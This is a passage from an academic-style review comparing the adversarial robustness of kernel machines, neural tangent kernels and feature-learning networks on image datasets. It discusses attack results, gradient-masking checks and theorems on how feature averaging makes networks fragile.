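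Infinite-width kernels also take a lot of computation, especially those for convolutional networks with pooling, which Yuan and Wu left out for this reason. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) report in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* that one such kernel took about 300 GPU hours to compute on CIFAR-10, compared with less than a minute for a Gaussian kernel. The slower kernel reduces the test error from around 40% to 10%.

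They spread the work over many machines and reached five million images, with a matrix that filled about 100 TB of disk. They solved the regression by conjugate gradients, which improves an approximate solution step by step and uses the matrix only to multiply vectors. This is enough to make predictions at that scale, but not to attack them. They ruled out one approximation because it required gradients through the kernel, which took too much computation.

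Researchers use several cheaper methods:

- Splitting the data into blocks ignores all kernel values between blocks. With blocks of 4,000 images, Yuan and Wu used about a tenth of the full CIFAR-10 matrix and needed around five hours.
- The Nyström method reconstructs the matrix from its columns for a small subset of the images. On 1.6 million images, Adlam and colleagues found it more accurate than blocks, but clearly less accurate than conjugate gradients on the full matrix.
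- Sketching estimates the kernel from random vectors. In the version that *Convergence and Sketching-Based Efficient Computation of Neural Tangent Kernel Weights* (2025) proposes, a training step with random numbers in place of the errors changes the outputs by roughly the kernel times those numbers. Each estimate costs one extra forward and backward pass.
- Distillation replaces the training set with a much smaller synthetic one. Mahowald and colleagues combine it with random projections that shorten the gradient vectors, and report savings of up to a factor of 100,000 on a mid-sized image task.
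- Chunking avoids holding the full matrix in memory. In *Force-Aware Neural Tangent Kernels for Scalable and Robust Active Learning of MLIPs* (2026), which uses the NTK to choose training data for models of atomic forces, the full matrix exhausted the computer's memory beyond about 60,000 examples. A chunked version handled 200,000 with under 6 GiB.

Most of these methods aim to preserve the kernel's overall structure or its predictions on clean inputs, which may not be enough for studying attacks. Nyström and distillation mainly keep the patterns with large eigenvalues, but the fragile features of a kernel predictor tend to have small ones, so an approximate predictor could look more robust than the exact one. Rounding errors cause a similar problem because they obscure the smallest eigenvalues first. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, 2020) found that numerical precision limits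 kernel performance once the dataset exceeds a critical size.

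## Fixed kernels and feature-learning networks compared under attack

Researchers can still fit a kernel to all the data in a set of about 60,000 small images, so they can attack kernel machines and trained networks side by side. Yadav and colleagues found that the kernel machines mostly did better, which suggests that a constant kernel is not what makes a model fragile. Theorists have also proved that feature-learning networks can end up fragile on simple data, even when robust networks exist for that data.

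### Kernel machines against small networks

Yadav and colleagues used FashionMNIST, KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters) and QMNIST (a reconstruction of MNIST), three datasets of small greyscale images with ten classes each. Their main networks were LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and fully connected networks with two to five layers. They also tested WRN-28-10, a much larger convolutional network. For each type of model, they chose the settings that gave the best accuracy on clean validation images.

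The kernel machines used one of two kernels:

Laplacian: K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ)

Gaussian: K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²))

The length scale σ sets how quickly the kernel value falls with distance. Neither kernel is an NTK. Yadav's group trained classifiers with each kernel using squared loss (ridge regression), hinge loss (support vector machine) and cross-entropy (kernel logistic regression). They attacked these classifiers with 100-step PGD and with AutoAttack's adaptive PGD on the cross-entropy loss. The table gives percentage accuracy under PGD with l∞ budgets.

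| Model | FashionMNIST, clean | FashionMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, clean | KMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 20/255 | KMNIST, 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 | 13.5 |
| Laplacian support vector machine | 90.0 | 69.1 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 | 11.4 |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 | 12.5 |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 89.6 | 50.7 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 | 3.9 |
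| LeNet-5 | 90.5 | 26.9 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 | 4.1 |
| WRN-28-10 | 93.6 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 | 0.1 |

On FashionMNIST the kernel machines are far more robust. On KMNIST, the large network, WRN-28-10, is well ahead of every kernel machine in the table at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the kernel machines lead only under stronger attacks. QMNIST shows the same pattern. At 8/255, Laplacian ridge regression and LeNet-5 both keep about 96% accuracy and WRN-28-10 keeps 98%. At 40/255, Laplacian ridge regression falls to 30.9%, LeNet-5 to 11.6% and WRN-28-10 to 0.1%. The paper's statement that kernel machines degrade more gracefully describes this pattern better than its headline claim that they are more robust.

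A model that classifies more clean images correctly can lose more accuracy under attack, so the group also compared models image by image. They took 388 FashionMNIST test images that every model classified correctly and searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled each model. The median perturbation needed to fool kernel logistic regression was larger than that for adversarially trained networks, and on KMNIST it was nearly twice as large.

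### How far to trust the largest gap

The most surprising result is that Gaussian logistic regression on KMNIST, without any adversarial training, keeps 73.4% accuracy under attacks of size 40/255, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet and 20.1% for an adversarially trained fully connected network. Both networks were trained against attacks of size 16/255, so the test attacks were 2.5 times as large.

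It is unclear why logistic regression with the Gaussian kernel keeps 73.4%. Ridge regression with the same kernel keeps only 12.5%, as does logistic regression with the Laplacian kernel, so neither the kernel nor the loss explains the result alone. The models may also differ in length scale. Logistic regression with the Gaussian kernel also has a lower clean accuracy, for example 87.0% on FashionMNIST, which suggests a smoother function that fits the data less closely.

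The other possibility is gradient masking, where a model's gradients mislead the attacker and hide adversarial examples that exist nearby. Yadav and colleagues checked for this with SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the loss L at pairs of nearby inputs:

g = (L(x + αΔ) − L(x − αΔ)) / (2α) × Δ

Here α is a small number and Δ is a random list of +1s and −1s. The attack averages g over 16 or 32 such lists. If it succeeded where PGD failed, the gradients PGD follows would be misleading.

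The SPSA check showed that PGD gave misleadingly high accuracy for one type of model, random-feature classifiers for the Laplacian kernel. On KMNIST at 20/255, their accuracy is 81.1% under PGD but only 8.6% under SPSA. These classifiers draw random frequencies from a distribution that produces some extremely high ones, so the gradient at a point can be a poor guide to how the output changes over a longer step.

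For the full kernel machines, SPSA was always weaker than PGD, and the group concluded that there was no gradient masking. This is weak evidence, because SPSA misses many adversarial examples that PGD finds. Against the Laplacian support vector machine on KMNIST at 40/255, accuracy is 69.2% under SPSA and 11.4% under PGD. A model could therefore pass this check and still have many undiscovered adversarial examples. The group checked Gaussian logistic regression on FashionMNIST and QMNIST, but not on KMNIST, where the 73.4% comes from. A simple further test would be to try adversarial examples computed on the other kernel machines.

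The group also trained kernel machines adversarially, at least approximately. They added a penalty of ε‖∇f(x_i)‖_1 to the logistic loss at each training input x_i. This penalty is the most that an l∞ attack of size ε can change the output, to first order. The penalised loss is an upper bound on the first-order attacked loss, and minimising it is a convex problem when there are two classes. The method needs a twice-differentiable kernel, which rules out the Laplacian kernel and the ReLU NTK. On KMNIST, logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel, trained with the ten-class version of the method, had 88.4% clean accuracy and 82.4% accuracy under attacks of size 20/255. Training took about a day, compared with 30 seconds for the ordinary version.

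### Harder images and learned features

The advantage of kernel machines nearly disappears on colour photographs. Yadav and colleagues tested only five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and the kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four of them, by up to four percentage points. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines under l2 attacks and more robust under l∞ attacks.

Experiments with actual NTKs on CIFAR-10 gave even less favourable results. Fu and Wang's plain three-layer kernels and Tsilivis and Kempe's wide two-layer networks lost nearly all their accuracy under perturbations of size 8/255.

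Recursive feature machines provide a more controlled test of the effect of feature learning because they change only the kernel. They replace K(x, x′) with K(√M x, √M x′), where the matrix M stretches some directions of the input and shrinks others. After fitting the predictor f, the method sets M to the average of ∇f(x_i)∇f(x_i)ᵀ over the training inputs, then refits f with the new kernel. The new kernel therefore gives more weight to directions in which the previous f changed steeply.

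On SVHN, the photographs of house numbers, this raised the clean accuracy of a Gaussian kernel machine by 20 percentage points but made it lose accuracy much faster under attack:

| l∞ budget | Fixed Gaussian kernel | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6 | 82.5 |
| 1/255 | 58.2 | 71.1 |
| 2/255 | 53.9 | 56.6 |
| 4/255 | 46.0 | 36.1 |
| 8/255 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| 20/255 | 21.3 | 9.8 |

With the Laplacian kernel, robust accuracy likewise fell with each round of feature learning. This is expected, because a perturbation along a stretched direction changes the kernel values more than it did before. The stretching also raises clean accuracy, so the learned features still give higher robust accuracy than the fixed kernel at very small perturbation budgets.

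The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of data. On a phishing-detection dataset of website properties, learning features raised accuracy under the mildest attack from 31.1% to 63.5%. On census records, learning features lowered accuracy from 51.2% to 38.0%, while a fully connected network had 64.2% accuracy. These figures include only altered records that satisfy the data's constraints, so each model's accuracy is measured on a slightly different set.

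### How close the Laplacian kernel is to the NTK

These results are relevant to wide networks only if Laplacian and Gaussian kernels behave like the NTK. For the Laplacian kernel, a link has been proved when inputs lie on a sphere. Geifman and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* that the two kernels then have the same eigenfunctions and their eigenvalues fall at the same rate. Chen and Xu (2021) proved in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* that, for ReLU networks of any fixed depth, the same functions have finite norm under both kernels.

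The shapes of the kernels near their peaks explain this. For two inputs of length 1 at a small angle φ, the two-layer ReLU NTK, divided by its largest value, is about 1 − φ/π, and the Laplacian kernel is about 1 − φ/σ. Both have a sharp peak, and their slopes are equal when σ = π. The Gaussian kernel is about 1 − φ²/(2σ²), which is flat at the top, so it can represent only much smoother functions.

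The Laplacian and Gaussian kernels are the two ends of the Matérn family, whose parameter ν sets how smooth the kernel is. Yadav and colleagues varied ν in ridge regression with σ fixed, and found that robust accuracy fell as the kernel became smoother on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, but showed no clear pattern on FashionMNIST. Smoothness does not seem to be the only factor, because the CIFAR-10 experiments suggest that the ReLU NTK is not among the more robust kernels, despite its low smoothness.

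The equivalence does not account for the length scale. Two kernels that represent the same functions can assign them very different norms, and with a finite training set those norms determine which function is learned. The Laplacian kernel has a tunable length scale σ, but the ReLU NTK of a network without biases does not. Multiplying every input by a constant a multiplies the whole kernel by a², which leaves the fully trained predictor's decisions unchanged.

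When the length scale σ is small, the nearest training input dominates the sum, so the Laplacian predictor approaches the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies that input's label. Yadav and colleagues found that smaller length scales generally made Laplacian ridge regression more robust but somewhat reduced its clean accuracy. Part of the Laplacian kernel's advantage may therefore come from its adjustable length scale, which the NTK lacks. Their comparison didn't include an NTK, so it couldn't test this.

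### Networks that learn features and are still fragile

The theorem of Wang and colleagues about lazy training leaves open whether a network whose weights move freely would become robust. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, showed that it need not. They consider a two-layer ReLU network with biases, both layers trained by gradient flow on the logistic or exponential loss. Other researchers had proved that once such a network fits the training set well enough, its weights θ converge in direction to a stationary point of the problem

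minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i; θ) ≥ 1 for every i

Gradient flow tends towards small weights that still give every training input a clear output. In a linear classifier, these weights also put the boundary as far as possible from the data, but in a network they can put it closer than necessary.

The training set has m inputs of length √d, all nearly at right angles to each other, and a fraction of at least c belongs to each class. A robust network exists for these data, and fooling it takes a perturbation of length proportional to √d, which is as large as the inputs themselves. But every stationary point can be fooled at every training input by moving it along

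z = η Σ_i y_i x_i

with a length of order √(d/(c²m)). If m is proportional to d and the inner products between different inputs stay bounded, this length doesn't grow with d at all.

Here η is positive, and the attacker subtracts z from inputs of class +1 and adds it to inputs of class −1. The direction of z depends only on the training data, so it is the same for every input and every network that gradient flow might reach, whatever the network's width or starting weights. The theorem therefore explains transfer between networks with different seeds without assuming that they share a kernel.

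Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new test inputs and larger training sets. Their data fall into k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. Cluster j has a label y_j and a centre μ_j of length √d, and its points scatter around the centre with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in each coordinate. With at least k ln² d training examples, gradient flow reaches a network that classifies new inputs accurately, but a perturbation of order √(d/(c²k)) along Σ_j y_j μ_j changes its prediction on almost all of them. By contrast, a network with one hidden unit per cluster withstands any perturbation up to √d/8.

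With a fixed share of clusters in each class, the trained network is thus less robust than it could be by a factor of order √k, where k is the number of clusters. But the theorem assumes very high-dimensional data. With ten exactly perpendicular centres, it requires about 50 million dimensions if σ = 1, or about 3,400 if the clusters are very tight, with σ = 1/√d. It also describes the direction that the weights approach after unlimited training, so a network whose training stops early may differ.

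Experiments suggest that the effect also occurs outside the theorem's conditions. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random points with random labels in d dimensions, with d between 100 and 1,000, using up to d^1.5 examples, far more than their theorem allows. A perturbation in a single direction, with length well below √d, still flipped the classification of all the training inputs with the smallest outputs, which made up at least 92% of the set. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. They trained until the loss was below 10^−30, which takes much longer than is usual in practice.

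### Why small weights lead to averaging

A simple case from Vardi and colleagues shows the mechanism. The input dimension is d = 784, and each of the 784 training inputs has a single nonzero coordinate, equal to 28, in a different position. Half have label +1 and half −1. The robust network gives each input x_i its own hidden unit, with weights 2x_i/d and bias −1. The bias keeps the unit inactive on all other training inputs, and an attacker has to move an input by at least 14 to change its predicted label.

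The biases make the robust network's parameter norm much larger. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by some number and dividing its output weight by the same number doesn't change the function it computes, so the unit's smallest possible contribution to ½‖θ‖² is the size of its incoming weights times the size of its output weight. For the robust network these products add up to about 786. Removing the biases and halving the incoming weights lowers the total to 28 without changing the outputs at the training inputs. But each training input then lies exactly on the edge where all the other units become active, and a perturbation of length 1.4 can reach the decision boundary.

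Sharing units between inputs reduces the total norm further. One unit's weights are the sum of all the class +1 inputs, divided by d, and a second unit does the same for class −1 with a negative output weight. These two units fit all 784 labels with a total norm of 1.41, the smallest possible for a network without biases. A perturbation of length 1 along Σ_i y_i x_i now flips the label of any training input. The attacker changes each coordinate by only 1/28, but every change affects the output because the units sum all the inputs of a class.

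In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove that gradient descent on clustered data produces such units. Each hidden neuron's weights become an average of cluster centres, although the network could have used each centre separately. They also report this averaging in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### A fixed kernel on the same data

The case with 784 inputs also allows a direct comparison with lazy training. The inputs are orthogonal, so the Gram matrix of the two-layer ReLU NTK is a multiple of the identity and the predictor weights every training input equally. Moving a training input along Σ_i y_i x_i flips the kernel predictor's output when the perturbation has length about 2, while the shared units of the feature-learning network flip at length 1. The same direction fools both networks, but the lazy network is somewhat more robust here.

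The predictor is a sum of parts, one for each training input. It is fragile because an attacker can change 784 such parts slightly, all in the same direction. A single part changes sign only after a perturbation of length 28. Small eigenvalues can't be the cause, because all the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are equal. The same averaging can therefore make both fixed kernels and learned features fragile.

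Whether a Laplacian kernel avoids this vulnerability depends on its length scale σ. If σ is very large compared with the distances between inputs, a perturbation of length 1.9 along this direction flips the label, almost the same as for the NTK. With σ = 6, the perturbation has to be ten times as long, about 19. As σ shrinks further, the predictor approaches the nearest-neighbour rule, for which no perturbation shorter than 19.8 changes the label at these points. Frei and colleagues make the same contrast for tight clusters, where the nearest-neighbour rule is accurate and withstands perturbations of order √d, but the trained network does not withstand them.

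Real images are not perpendicular to one another, and the nearest-neighbour rule classifies photographs poorly. This fits the experiments, in which kernel machines did best on simple greyscale images and lost most of their advantage on CIFAR-10.

### Activations and supervision that discourage averaging

If averaging makes a network vulnerable, discouraging it should make the network more robust. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replace the ReLU with a polynomial version. On clustered data, each neuron then tends to learn the direction of one cluster centre, and the trained classifier withstands attacks of constant radius. In their tests on real datasets, shallow networks with the new activation were also much more robust than shallow ReLU networks.

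One reason is the total output weight that each solution needs. Suppose each class has 50 clusters with perpendicular centres, each unit's weight vector has length 1, and its response is the pth power of the cosine between its weights and the input. A single unit that points at the average of the 50 centres has a cosine of 1/√50 with each, so it needs an output weight of 50^(p/2) to produce an output of 1. Using a separate unit for each cluster takes a total output weight of 50. The shared unit therefore needs less weight when p = 1, as for the ReLU (about 7), the same when p = 2, and more when p = 3 (about 354).

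Li, Pan and colleagues argue that more detailed supervision can also improve robustness, because a network trained to predict an input's cluster, and not just its class, can't rely on one average per class.

Separate features don't guarantee robustness either. Lee and Chung's theory of robust overfitting uses a network with a cubic activation, which should favour separate features, but the network still becomes fragile by memorising noise. In their theorem, there are only a few training images that the network can't learn robustly, at most of order log d. In their experiments, the number depended strongly on the architecture. It was 8,979 CIFAR-10 training images for the small MobileNet-V2 and 1,697 for WRN-28-10.

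### Which explanations survive

Lazy training is not the general cause of adversarial examples. The networks in the theorems on clustered data learn features and are still fragile, and some kernel machines with fixed kernels are fairly robust. The theorem of Wang and colleagues concerns networks that keep a large random initial function, so Lee and Chung read too much into it when they cite it as showing that the lazy regime can't explain robustness. Letting the weights move freely doesn't by itself make a network robust. Networks in Wang's experiments became robust once their weights could move far enough, but they were trained on attacked inputs.

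Random initialisation can still cause adversarial examples in the special case where the initial function f_0 is large and training barely changes the weights. It can't explain the fragility of kernel machines, which have no initial function, or a perturbation that fools every network that gradient flow might reach.

Averaging is the best-supported explanation because it accounts for fragility in both fixed-kernel and feature-learning networks, predicts the attack direction from the data, and suggests changes that have made networks more robust. The proofs cover only two-layer networks and well-separated clusters, so we don't know how much of a deep image classifier's fragility comes from averaging.

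The choice of kernel also affects robustness, but the kernel family matters less than the length scale, the loss and how closely the predictor fits the data. A learned kernel can also be more robust than a fixed one, as the kernels learned during adversarial training were. Separating these effects would require attacking the ReLU NTK, Laplacian kernels with several length scales, and one network trained both lazily and with feature learning, all on the same images and at matched clean accuracy.
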